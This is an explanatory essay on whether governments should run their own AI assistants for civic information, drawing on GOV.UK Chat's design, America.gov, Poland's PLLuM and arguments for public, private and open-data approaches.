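# Should governments operate their own AI assistants for civic information?

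## What a civic information assistant is and who can run one

A civic information assistant is an AI system that answers the public's questions about dealing with the state. Civic information is what a person needs to know to vote, claim a benefit, pay tax, use a public service or follow the law. Examples include the last day to register for an election, the childcare support open to a new parent, and whether a driver who turns 70 has to renew a licence. Britain launched an assistant called GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, and the United States followed with America.gov in September. Both are official assistants, which means that a public body offers them in its own name, regardless of who built the underlying technology. Millions of people put the same questions to private assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which companies offer in their own names. Some people want public bodies to run their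 own assistants, some would leave the answers to companies, and others want governments to publish the facts in a form that every assistant can use.

A mistake in civic information does more harm than a wrong answer about a film or a recipe, because people act on it and often cannot undo the result. States United, an American democracy organisation, tested how chatbots handle voters' questions. According to its *AI and Elections* (2026), voters whose answers come from the wrong year, the wrong state or an outdated page can miss a deadline, submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place. Election rules differ across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, so an answer can be true in general but wrong for the person who reads it. That person is also badly placed to notice the error, because they asked about something they didn't already know.

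An accurate answer can still do harm if it leaves out something the person needs in order to act. For example, a chatbot might correctly explain how voter registration works but not mention the website where the voter can register.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people ask AI systems for civic information. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily. Searching for information was the most common purpose, at 42% of all adults (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Six in ten said they read the AI summaries above search results, so many people get AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom found that 54%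 of adults used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). None of these figures separates civic questions from other questions. Use also varies widely by age. Roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, although this group has many questions about pensions and health cover.

### One question, step by step

If a parent asks the GOV.UK app "Can I get help with childcare costs?", an AI system called a language model writes the reply. On its own, a language model relies on its training data, some of which will be out of date. GOV.UK Chat therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant pages and the language model then writes an answer from them.

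The deployer is the body that puts an AI system before users and decides its instructions, sources and limits. For GOV.UK Chat, that is the Government Digital Service, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The agency's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, describes the design when the service was still in a small test, and its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds to that account. The model and the page counts may have changed since the 2025 record.

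The agency indexes GOV.UK's pages before the parent asks anything. The site holds more than 700,000 pages. The agency filters out types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot, which left about 100,000 pages at the time of the record. Software then splits these pages at their headings into about 700,000 chunks, and a second kind of model (Amazon's Titan) converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the new version goes into the index.

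The deployer first decides which pages count as sources. The Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), rules out both external sites, including the national statistics office's, and the separate sites where departments run services such as Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The same rule excludes a local council's page about nurseries and anything the parent told the government in an earlier application.

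The system first uses simple pattern-matching to check the childcare question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model then classifies any message that passes, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and picks a response from a set that the team fixed in advance. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask a clarifying question. It might well do so here, since help with childcare tends to depend on the child's age and whether the parents work.

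A guardrail is a check that blocks or changes certain questions or answers. It stops queries that the team considers harmful or inappropriate. A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines to answer. The deployer also decides which topics to refuse, and can have the assistant answer some questions on a subject and refuse others. For example, GOV.UK Chat will explain the guidance on childcare support, but it does not try to advise parents on which scheme to choose.

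The system then turns the question into numbers too and searches for the chunks closest in meaning, so a page can match even if it never uses the phrase "childcare costs". The team also gave every type of document on GOV.UK a weight, so that current and relevant material ranks higher. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes a very similar question, about what help a new parent can get, where the answer combines support from the tax authority, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education. If the search missed one of the three, the parent would get an incomplete answer and might never claim the money.

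The departments write those pages. The agency concedes that its assistant "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK", and it has asked departments to give more priority to clear writing.

The system then sends the question and the chosen chunks to the writing model, along with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the deployer that the user normally does not see. In October 2025 the model was Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic. GOV.UK Chat's system prompt instructs the model to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance, write in GOV.UK style and disregard what it learned in training. The last instruction cannot be strictly enforced, because the model needs its training to read and write. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the system gives a partial answer and points to the nearest relevant page.

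Before the parent sees the draft, the system runs it through a language model again to check its tone and quality and to catch any advice that has slipped in. It withholds a draft that fails. These checks add to the wait, and answers in the pilots took 10.7 seconds on average, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team would like to show each answer as the model writes it, but would have to redesign some of the guardrails, which now check the whole text.

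GOV.UK Chat answers users on their phones with a short text and links to the GOV.UK pages behind it. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three screens that first-time users go through before they get an answer, covering the tool's purpose, the fact that AI makes mistakes, and the use of conversation data. The terms of use, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), make users responsible for checking the accuracy of the answers, although they know the least about the rules they are asking about. This is a real duty because accuracy was 90% in the agency's own tests.

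The agency keeps the question and answer on its systems for 12 months so that staff can monitor quality and misuse. Caching is a different practice, in which the service gives a later user the text it produced for an earlier one. This saves time and money, but a correction may not reach everyone at once. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that America.gov may reuse some answers for up to two hours.

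### The control points

Six decisions along this route shape what the parent reads. None of them requires the deployer to build or retrain a model.

| Control point | Who decides for GOV.UK Chat | What a different choice could do to the childcare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which pages count as sources | Government Digital Service | Adding council websites could bring in local help; dropping one department's pages would remove its scheme |
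| What the pages say | The departments that publish on GOV.UK | An outdated income limit on a page would turn up in the answer |
| Which model writes | Government Digital Service, from the models available | Another model might overlook a condition in the same text, or respond faster |
| What the system prompt orders | Government Digital Service | An order to be brief could squeeze out an exception; an order to praise a scheme would colour every reply about it |
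| Which topics the assistant refuses | Government Digital Service | If the assistant could give advice, it might recommend one scheme over another |
| How long answers are stored for reuse | Government Digital Service | A stored answer could outlast a change in the rules |

Outsiders can inspect some of these points far more easily than others. Anyone can read the GOV.UK pages and follow the links under an answer, but the system prompt is not public. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) records the agency's decision to publish the program code but keep the prompts private. Its testers had found that the prompts would give a significant advantage to anyone trying to jailbreak the system, that is, to trick it into output outside its intended use. The prompts also contain inflammatory examples of what the assistant must not do, and the agency feared that publishing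 them would harm its reputation. The security reason is the stronger of the two. The public can therefore find out which pages an answer came from, but not what instructions the model had when it wrote the answer. Anyone trying to enforce a neutrality mandate, meaning a law, order or contract term that requires an assistant to be politically impartial, would face the same gap.

### Four arrangements

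A government that wants the most control can train its own model. Poland has gone furthest in this direction among the countries discussed here. The assistant in mObywatel, the national app for citizens, runs on a Polish language model called PLLuM. OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026) describes the assistant's purpose as providing a safe and verified alternative to general chatbots for official matters. Interoperable Europe's *Poland Builds Open Source AI Assistant in Mobile Citizen Application* (2025) presents the model as a publicly funded open-source project.

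Whether a government has its "own model" is a matter of degree, since even Poland did not build all of its PLLuM models from scratch. EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to summarise their training material. In its summary, *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026), Poland's digital ministry, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, explains that it made the smallest of three PLLuM versions by training an existing model further. Another version's name includes "Llama", the name of a model family from the American company Meta.

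Most official assistants belong to a second arrangement, in which a public body runs the service on a company's model. GOV.UK Chat and America.gov both work this way. America.gov uses Google's Gemini and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company, and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). When a reader of the British agency's blog asked why Britain had not hosted an open model itself, the product manager, Sam Dub, replied that the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and had chosen for accuracy within an acceptable delay. A government can use a company's model without giving the company access to the public's questions. The British copy of Claude, for example, runs in cloud accounts that the Government Digital Service controls, and Anthropic cannot see what people ask.

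In a third arrangement, a company rather than the public body runs the assistant, which answers from official pages. ChatGPT and Google's search summaries already do this in part. States United counted 3,481 links in the answers the two gave to election questions in early 2026. Of these, 41.5% went to state and local government sites and 12.3% to Wikipedia. The company chooses the sources, the instructions and which questions to refuse, while the government controls only the content of its own pages. Those who want governments to concentrate on publishing facts are relying on that control alone.

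The fourth possibility is to give the service to an arm's-length body, which is publicly funded but whose decisions ministers or the president cannot direct day to day, as with many public broadcasters. None of the services described above works this way, and the Government Digital Service sits inside a ministry. An arm's-length body could still rent a commercial model. It would also depend on departments for the text of the guidance, so departments would keep control of the second of the six control points, and the body's independence would cover the other five.

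Because the second arrangement is so common, the choice between "government" and "private" is mostly a choice of who deploys the model. *About GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) tells users that the tool runs on the same language model as Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot. A parent who put the childcare question to both would be using the same model with different instructions, sources and refusal policies. GOV.UK Chat has also changed models while remaining a government service under the same agency. It started on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). The choice of model still affects the service. The Government Digital Service attributes part of its gain in accuracy to better models from its suppliers, and a public body that rents a model also takes on whatever tendencies the company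 has trained into it.

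## The case for governments running their own assistants

Some supporters of official assistants want a public body to run the service, even if a company supplies the model, as with GOV.UK Chat and America.gov. Others want governments to build the model as well. Several arguments for running a service do little to support building a model, and vice versa.

### The duty to explain the rules

A state makes rules and can penalise people who get them wrong. One argument for a government assistant is that the state therefore owes people an explanation they can use, and that a correct page nobody can find does not meet that duty.

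Liz Kendall, Britain's Technology Secretary, made a version of this case when GOV.UK Chat launched. "For too long, navigating government has felt like a full-time job," she said in the government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026). People had to search more than 80,000 pages of guidance or phone a helpline. According to Computer Weekly, the tax authority alone receives around 100,000 calls a day, and the driver licensing agency handles about 45,000 letters a day. The government cited research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions, which would leave staff more time for complex cases. Staff may save less time than this suggests, because some people will phone anyway to confirm an answer. The helplines will stay open for those who need them.

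A government can also connect an assistant to its own services. The Government Digital Service is exploring ways for GOV.UK Chat to handle simple transactions, an idea inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and to pass users to a department's support staff. A private assistant could do this only if the government gave it access to the same systems.

Governments might also meet this duty to explain with better-written pages or more call handlers. The Government Digital Service chose a chatbot because people's expectations are changing, and it cites an Ofcom figure that 75% of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes.

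### Sources, motives and oversight

A public body can restrict its assistant to official pages, so that it never bases an answer on a blog post or an old news story. People in the British user research said they valued the direct links to the guidance. But a company could restrict its own assistant in the same way, so this benefit does not depend on who owns the service.

A company would find it harder to give up its commercial motive. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, two of the most persistent advocates of public AI, have pressed this point for several years. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), they compared the AI systems of the late 2020s to a butler who hears everything and secretly works for a corporation. They and the lawyer Norman Eisen later cited two earlier markets in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024). In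 their account, free search and social media paid for themselves through advertising and eroded privacy, while ride-hailing firms used investors' money to squeeze out competitors and then raised prices.

A commercial assistant might direct someone who asks how to file a tax return to paid software when a free official form would do. The examples from search and ride-hailing make this plausible, but they don't measure how chatbots answer such questions. A ministry has no software to sell, although critics reply that a sitting government has its own reason to slant the answers.

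The third argument is that public institutions and voters can demand changes to an official assistant. Legislators can question the minister responsible, auditors can examine what it costs and how well it works, and voters can remove the government. A company's managers answer mainly to its investors, and a legislature usually has to pass a law before it can tell them what to do. These powers are blunt, since few people will choose a government because of its chatbot. They also do not compensate people who lose money because of a wrong answer, which is a matter for the law. Their main value is that they apply to decisions the public cannot see. For example, a parliamentary committee could ask to read GOV.UK Chat's unpublished system prompt.

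### People who cannot pay for advice

People who cannot afford an accountant or an immigration lawyer depend on free help, and many miss out. The British government says in a press release that people near retirement often fail to claim what they are owed because they do not know about it or find the process daunting. Big Issue, a British magazine that campaigns against poverty, puts unclaimed benefits and financial support at around £24 billion a year. More than 100,000 eligible families in England do not take up their funded childcare hours, according to MadeForMums' *New GOV.UK AI tool launches to help parents check childcare funding*. A free assistant that works at any hour could help people learn what they are owed, but it would do less about a daunting process if it only explained the forms.

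Language is another part of the equity argument. In *Why US States Are the Best Labs for Public AI*, Pascal and Sanders (2025) argue that companies have an incentive to tune machine translation for communities with more market power, even if others need it more. They point to SEA-LION, a model that a public agency in Singapore developed because corporate models under-represented Southeast Asian languages.

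GOV.UK Chat is free, but not everyone can easily use it. It works only in a smartphone app and requires a GOV.UK One Login account, though the agency says it will explore a web version. Computer Weekly reported compatibility problems that may affect people who rely on assistive technology. The government names older people among the main beneficiaries, but they may be slow to adopt it. Pew Research Center found low use of chatbots among older Americans, and the same may be true in Britain. GOV.UK Chat also explains guidance but does not advise on a person's own case, so it is a poor substitute for an accountant or a welfare adviser.

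### From a public service to a public model

The Roosevelt Institute (2026), an American think tank, defines a public option as a policy tool in which the government is directly involved in providing a good or service. Schneier and Sanders want one for AI. In a 2023 essay, they called for the US government to fund and direct a programme to develop models that anyone could reuse. The 2024 proposal added an agency, the "Centers for AI Services", modelled on the body that runs America's public health insurance programmes. It would build and maintain general-purpose models and might offer the public a basic chatbot based on them, leaving more specialised products to private firms. Companies would have to match or beat the public model on price, quality and ethical practice.

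The two authors considered having the government license models from companies, which would be cheaper, but decided that this "doesn't go far enough". A customer can't see in detail how a company trained its model or control the process. The company decides which data to use, how to correct the model's behaviour during training and whose interests come first when it tries to limit harm. The Financial Times' *Should the public sector build its own AI?* raises a similar concern, that it would be difficult to force companies to build models that respect certain cultural values.

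This objection to renting is weaker for most civic questions than for AI in general. If a driver asks when to renew a licence, the answer is on an official page, and the model's training mainly affects how well it reads and rephrases that page. Training matters more when the official text doesn't answer the question or when the question touches on a political dispute.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, restated the proposal in June as an alternative to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half the stock of the leading AI companies. They object that a government with shares in these firms would gain from their profits and so have a reason to be lenient with them. They prefer the example of Apertus, a model that researchers at Swiss universities trained on licensed data with public supercomputers. They admit that Apertus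 does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they rate it far higher on transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules. Such a model might embarrass companies over copyright, but it is less clear how it would push them to give better answers.

In *There's something else we should be worrying about* (2026), the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein argues that the policy debate has concentrated on preventing harm, when it also matters how AI is used, for what and by whom. The blog post *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), which carries an AI-written summary of the column, lists his proposals. They include a publicly controlled model close to the best that companies have, cheaper computing power for universities and public agencies, guaranteed government purchases of AI solutions to public problems, and new public datasets. Using AI to help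 people navigate government services is a separate item on the list, and a government could adopt it without the public model.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on Schneier's website, goes further by proposing that the government turn the two companies into public agencies if they collapse.

The arguments divide as follows between the two aims.

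| Argument | Support for running a service | Support for building a model |
|---|---|---|
| The state must explain its rules | Strong, if people will use a chatbot | None; a clear explanation does not depend on who trained the model |
| Answers should come from official pages | Strong, though a company could do the same | None; the deployer chooses the sources |
| A public body has nothing to sell | Strong | Some; a rented model may keep tendencies from the company's training |
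| Legislators and voters can demand changes | Covers sources, instructions and refusals | Extends to training data and methods |
| Some people cannot pay for advice | Strong, if they can get access | None |
| Companies neglect some languages | Some | Strong where rented models handle the language badly |
| Public competition would discipline AI companies | Little; a government that rents a model is their customer | Strong; this is the main argument for a public option |

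Public ownership does not guarantee public control. Sanders and Schneier warn against "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. They argue that technology companies often use this idea to sell to governments, and that the public may pay without gaining control. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani also support public AI, but they treat funding as only the start. They see who controls the system and who decides its purpose as political choices that voters should make.

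### Why some supporters would start with US states

Pascal and Sanders wrote in April 2025 that they had "no faith" in federal AI under the Trump administration and proposed that states go first. One of their reasons is trust. In a 2023 Gallup survey, 59% of Americans trusted their state government and 67% their local government, while trust in the federal government was very low. They also argue that state leaders are closer to the people who use public services and can fit a tool to local needs. Small states could share the cost with their neighbours, as they already do with energy grids.

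Much American civic information, including the rules on elections and driving licences, is specific to each state, so a state assistant would draw on fewer, more consistent pages than a national one. It would still need federal sources for questions about income tax or Social Security. The trust figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gallup asked about governments, not about AI run by governments.

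Another argument for government-run assistants is political stability. In most states, one party controls both the executive and the legislature, which makes it easier to sustain a technology project for years. But single-party control also weakens the argument from oversight, because the legislators who are supposed to question the operator would often belong to the governor's party.

In 2025 the states had made little progress on public AI. New York's Empire AI was mainly a computing centre for research. Massachusetts had authorised $100 million for an AI hub whose aims included better public services. Pascal and Sanders themselves called public AI "more an aspiration than an alternative, for now".

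### Cost and technical skill

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, raised practical objections to Klein's proposal in *The government has no business in AI*. CEI predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, that the government would have to compete with the richest companies in history for scarce engineers and chips, and that politicians would fight over where to put the data centres. It also cites Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, which failed at its launch despite years of preparation.

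Supporters have answered the cost objection in two ways. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders accepted that a single training run for a competitive model cost more than $100 million, but replied that governments are among the few bodies able to pay. Under the 2024 proposal, the agency would be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. Pascal and Sanders propose a cheaper approach. They would leave the most advanced models to companies and have small public teams adapt open-source ones, a job they compare to running a healthcare exchange rather than curing cancer. The comparison is awkward because Healthcare.gov, the federal exchange, had serious technical failures when it launched in 2013. They concede that operating such systems well "is not easy".

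On whether governments have the skill to run an assistant, Sanders and colleagues point out that federal agencies already run space observatories, nuclear weapons programmes and particle colliders. They acknowledge that the Webb space telescope cost billions of dollars more and took decades longer than planned, but say private firms have such failures too. Harvard's Ash Center recommends building AI expertise across government. Pascal and Sanders suggest recruiting technologists for short periods of public service or working with volunteer groups, as Taiwan does.

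CEI's objections apply mostly to building a model. CEI grants that government is "pretty good" at distributing data and administering programmes under well-defined rules, and explaining those rules is similar work. Britain has also shown that a public team can put a service on a rented model into use. According to the Government Digital Service, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two pilots, though these figures don't measure the accuracy of the answers. GOV.UK Chat then handled over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks between its quiet release in March 2026 and its official launch. That is about 300 a day, before any publicity, compared with the tax authority's 100,000 calls, so the early figures are weak evidence of cost or reliability at full scale.

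Pascal and Sanders warn that software vendors overcharge public agencies and lock them into contracts, and they expect public AI to be cheaper in the medium term, though they give no figures. A government can reduce the risk of lock-in without training its own model if its service doesn't depend on any single one, as Britain did when it moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's technology to Anthropic's.

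## The case for leaving the answers to private assistants

If companies supply the models anyway, a government could also let those companies answer the public's questions. CEI comes closest to this position in its article against Klein's public model, though the article does not discuss civic information. The economist Jeremy Nighohossian wrote it in June 2026, almost four months before America.gov opened, so he was objecting to a proposal rather than a working service. He accepts that government should use AI tools but thinks it should not develop them, just as it should not build its own phones or operating systems.

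The strongest case against official assistants is that companies improve their assistants faster than a ministry can, people already use them, and no single official decides what all of them say. By this argument, a government assistant would cost public money, reach few people and give whoever holds office a new way to influence the public.

### Whether government can keep up

Besides Healthcare.gov, Nighohossian's evidence is the American tax agency, which needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a programming language that private firms have almost abandoned. He is arguing against governments building their own models, but both examples are services that an agency ran for the public, so they are better evidence about running an assistant. He also expects politicians to attach conditions to a public data centre, such as union staff or American-made equipment,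 as they did with the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories. That concern is about building, and it doesn't apply to a service on a rented model, which needs no data centre of its own.

Britain's experience partly supports the argument that governments move too slowly to run their own AI assistants. The Government Digital Service built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, launched the service in May 2026 and still called it experimental that August. It spent some of that time on pilots and on security checks with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Meanwhile, British visits to ChatGPT rose from 368 million in the first eight months of 2024 to 1.8 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025). But GOV.UK Chat did not become obsolete, because the team could replace its model. An assistant whose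 model is some months behind the supplier's best can still explain how to renew a driving licence, since licence rules change far more slowly than language models do.

Private assistants have a clearer advantage in the range of sources they can read. Ross Martin, a British information service for tax advisers, points out that GOV.UK Chat does not draw on the tax authority's manuals, and expects it to be of little use beyond basic tax questions. An assistant that searches the web can read those public manuals and the local council's page about nurseries, but it can also pick up a forum post or a page from the wrong year. The agency that runs GOV.UK Chat chose its narrow range of sources, though, and could widen it without handing the job to a company.

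### Buying instead of building

In *AI.gov*, a 2025 commentary in Nextgov, the entrepreneur Nicolas Chaillan attacked a US government plan for an in-house chatbot, largely on procurement grounds. He argued that federal rules require agencies to buy commercial products where they can, and that in-house tools tend to have half the features of commercial ones and often cost more than a licence. Companies spend millions getting security approval to sell to government, and he thinks they will stop if agencies then compete with them. He also warned that employees who dislike the official tool will turn to unapproved ones and leak confidential information.

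Chaillan has a commercial interest in this advice because he founded Ask Sage, which supplies AI to US government bodies. He also has direct experience of government software from serving as the first chief software officer of the US Air Force and Space Force. He gives no cost figures for either option.

The tool he criticized was for government staff, not the public, and was meant to connect to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agency was therefore already buying the models, and the dispute was over who should write the software around them. A ministry could follow his advice fully and still have an official assistant, by buying a complete chatbot, putting its own name on it, and choosing the sources and refusals. The argument for buying rather than building is strong against training a public model and offers some support for not writing custom software, but it gives a government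 little reason not to offer an assistant at all. The exception is the complaint about duplication, since the public can already use free private assistants. Private contractors did most of the work on Healthcare.gov, so buying doesn't guarantee a working product either.

### Who chooses the sources and values

Nighohossian's most serious argument is about who controls an AI system. Somebody has to decide which sources it relies on, which values it reflects and how it balances competing aims. In a public system, he argues, the relative weight given to the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times might depend on who is in power. He cites the first year of President Trump's second term as a sign of how far a president's influence can extend across government.

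He says this about a government-built model, but it applies at least as much to a service that runs on a rented one. Retraining a model takes time and specialist staff, whereas a deployer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Renting from a company therefore does not protect users from a government that wants to slant the answers.

The danger is small for routine questions but grows when people ask whether a benefit cut was fair or whether officials ran an election honestly. A government could tell its assistant to refuse such questions, but opponents can fairly object that someone who reports to a minister would still decide which questions count as political.

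Companies have owners with political views too, and officials can put pressure on them. FIRE, an American free-speech group, describes how Missouri's attorney general treated one of ChatGPT's rankings as possible consumer fraud. Defenders of private assistants can reply that a company can refuse, publish the demand or go to court, and that a politician would have to win over several companies at once. A minister who wants to change an official assistant only has to instruct the staff. This reply is convincing as long as the companies are willing to resist.

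### Competition when users cannot check the answer

This view relies on competition instead of political control. Someone who gets a poor answer can compare it with another assistant's and switch. People do move between assistants. Turner reported for the technology site Digit that ChatGPT led YouGov's first ranking of AI brands in Britain, preferred by 30% of AI users, but Gemini gained the most ground between March and July 2026. The monthly audience of Claude's website more than tripled between January and April, according to IAB UK's *AI Usage Statistics* (2026).

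These movements may have nothing to do with civic information. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reported that about one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT seek information of any kind, and questions about government can be only some of those. People choose an assistant for everything it does, so few would give up one that writes good emails because it got an income limit wrong, even if they noticed the error.

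Users often would not notice that an assistant had given them a wrong answer. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a repair deep inside a car engine. Much civic information is like this. A parent who is wrongly told that they don't qualify for childcare support doesn't apply, so no official ever corrects the mistake. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place does find out, but perhaps too late to vote. Competition should work better on qualities that users can see, such as speed and clear writing. It may even reduce accuracy if people prefer a confident answer to one that says the rule depends on their circumstances.

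Asking two assistants helps when they disagree, because the user then knows to check the official page. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models learn from much of the same text and can retrieve the same outdated page. If each assistant were wrong on one question in ten and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one question in a hundred. If they failed on exactly the same questions, both would be wrong on one in ten, and asking the second assistant would not help.

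The best reply is that not every user has to check the answers. A few expert testers can do it and publish the results, which gives companies a reason to improve their assistants for everyone. States United has done this for election questions. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared models' answers to more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about public services with the official guidance, and the results raised doubts about whether people can rely on the answers. Such testing can make up for some of what users cannot see, provided that bad publicity hurts a company's business. The same testers can examine an official assistant, but a ministry loses no revenue when people give up on its chatbot, so it could keep a poor one running for years.

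### Whether a few companies are enough

In March, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI. In the previous week, 31% said they had used ChatGPT, 21% Gemini, 11% Microsoft's Copilot, 8% Meta AI, 5% Grok and 3% Claude. Three more services had 1% or 2% each. The top three received about three-quarters of all mentions of these nine services.

Other measures suggest that many people rely mainly on one company. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, 44% of American adults in Pew Research Center's 2026 survey had used ChatGPT and 49% used any chatbot. That means roughly nine in ten chatbot users had tried ChatGPT. In Britain, ChatGPT accounted for 76% of the time people spent on AI tools in January 2026, according to IAB UK. That figure overstates its lead because it excludes AI inside other products, such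 as Google Search and WhatsApp.

Having half a dozen companies offer assistants gives considerable protection against one politician dictating every answer, since all of them would have to give in. It gives much less protection against one company's errors or bias, because a person who uses only ChatGPT still depends on OpenAI's decisions about which sources to use and which questions to refuse.

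Taken alone, the wish for more variety favors an official assistant, which would add another deployer with different motives. It would add little variety in models, since most official assistants rent theirs. Opponents can answer that a government is not an ordinary new entrant. *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants America.gov to be the main portal for federal services. *GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) contrasts the British tool with commercial ones and assures readers that its answers are up to date because they come only from official content. An official name could therefore earn an assistant more trust than its accuracy deserves. This objection would be much stronger if a government closed its helplines or blocked private assistants from its pages. Britain has said it will keep its helplines.

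### How many people an official assistant reaches

The practical argument for private assistants is that people already use them. In an Ofcom survey, 64% of British adults had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. The app that GOV.UK Chat depends on started slowly. It opened in July 2025, and by that November, without a major publicity campaign, fewer than one in 200 adults were using it, according to PublicTechnology's *GOV.UK App passes 250,000 downloads* (2025). In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026), a minister estimated that the app had over 230,000 active users in mid-March and confirmed that the government had set no numerical target for growth.

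Other government apps have done far better. Digital Health's *Record 39 million people registered for the NHS App* gives figures for England's health service, and the tax authority, HMRC, has published its own. The counts below measure different things, so they give only a sense of scale.

| Service | People | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | More than 7,800 users | First seven weeks, to mid-May 2026 | Government Digital Service |
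| GOV.UK app | 563,000 registered users | May 2026 | Trendall |
| HMRC app | 7.6 million users | 2025 to 2026 | HMRC |
| AI tools in Britain, all purposes | 24 million users | January 2026 | IAB UK |
| NHS App | More than 39 million registered users | End of 2025 | Digital Health |

About 1.4% of the app's registered users had tried GOV.UK Chat by its official launch, asking about two questions each. These figures predate any publicity, so they are a poor guide to eventual demand. By July the app had passed 600,000 downloads, and the agency said only that "thousands" of people were using the chatbot.

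The two successful apps show that many people will use government software, but people open them for things that no private assistant can do by itself. NHS App users ordered 67.8 million repeat prescriptions in a year, and the HMRC app shows people their own tax code and pay. GOV.UK Chat only explains public guidance, as ChatGPT can, so it has to win users through accuracy or trust. It might reach many more people on the GOV.UK website, which averaged 85 million visits a month in 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026).

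Low take-up is a reason to doubt the value of running a separate service, but not the value of building a public model, which could reach people through other organisations' products. A service with few users can still be useful if it costs little and helps people whom private assistants serve badly. The agency is now working to help people with little or no experience of AI ask their first question.

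About two-thirds of visits to GOV.UK, the British government's website, already come through private search engines such as Google and Bing, and visits from AI sites, above all ChatGPT, have increased noticeably. Unless official assistants become far more widely used, most people who ask an AI about government rules will ask a private company's assistant, whose answers will depend partly on what the government has published.

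## The case for publishing official facts for every assistant to use

A government can improve the answers that private assistants give without running an assistant of its own. Under this middle position, it publishes its rules, deadlines and eligibility tests in a form that software can read reliably, and any company, charity or public body may build on them. Ministers would have no role in the conversations, and people would get the facts from the assistants they already use.

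Andrew Merluzzi, a fellow at Georgetown University's Beeck Center, makes this case in Governing's *AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help*. He argues that AI tools are more likely to use text that is easy to extract, so if official guidance is hard to read, "public-facing policy becomes whatever an AI system can retrieve most easily". The resulting mistakes also create extra calls and casework for agencies.

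### One rule in three formats

Suppose that until 31 March, a couple could get a heating grant if their income was below £21,000 a year. On 1 April, the limit rose to £22,500. On 10 April, a couple with an income of £22,000 ask an assistant whether they qualify, and under the new limit they do.

Suppose the rule sits in a 40-page PDF. The retrieval system first has to extract the text. The limit is in a table, and extraction can separate the figures from the headings that show which household each one applies to. The date of issue is on the cover, so the chunk with the limit may carry no date. If last year's PDF is still online, its chunk will match the question as well as the new one. The language model may then write £21,000, and the couple won't apply.

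Agencies often put such rules in an online calculator instead. The applicant enters a postcode, household size and income, and the result appears on the fourth screen. Software that collects web pages usually doesn't fill in forms, so it finds only the first screen. The assistant has to get the limit elsewhere, perhaps from a news story from the previous winter.

A structured record gives each fact its own labelled field:

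| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scheme and area | Heating grant, England |
| Income limit for a couple | £22,500 a year |
| In force | 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 |
| Exception | No income limit for people on a disability benefit |
| Last day to apply | 30 November 2026 |
| Last changed | 1 April 2026 |
| Official page | A web address that stays the same every year |

Software can select the record whose area and dates fit the question, read the limit and compare it with £22,000. Because the record's address is stable, the department can replace the record each April, and every later lookup will get the new limit. But the language model writes the reply, so it can still leave out the exception or the closing date.

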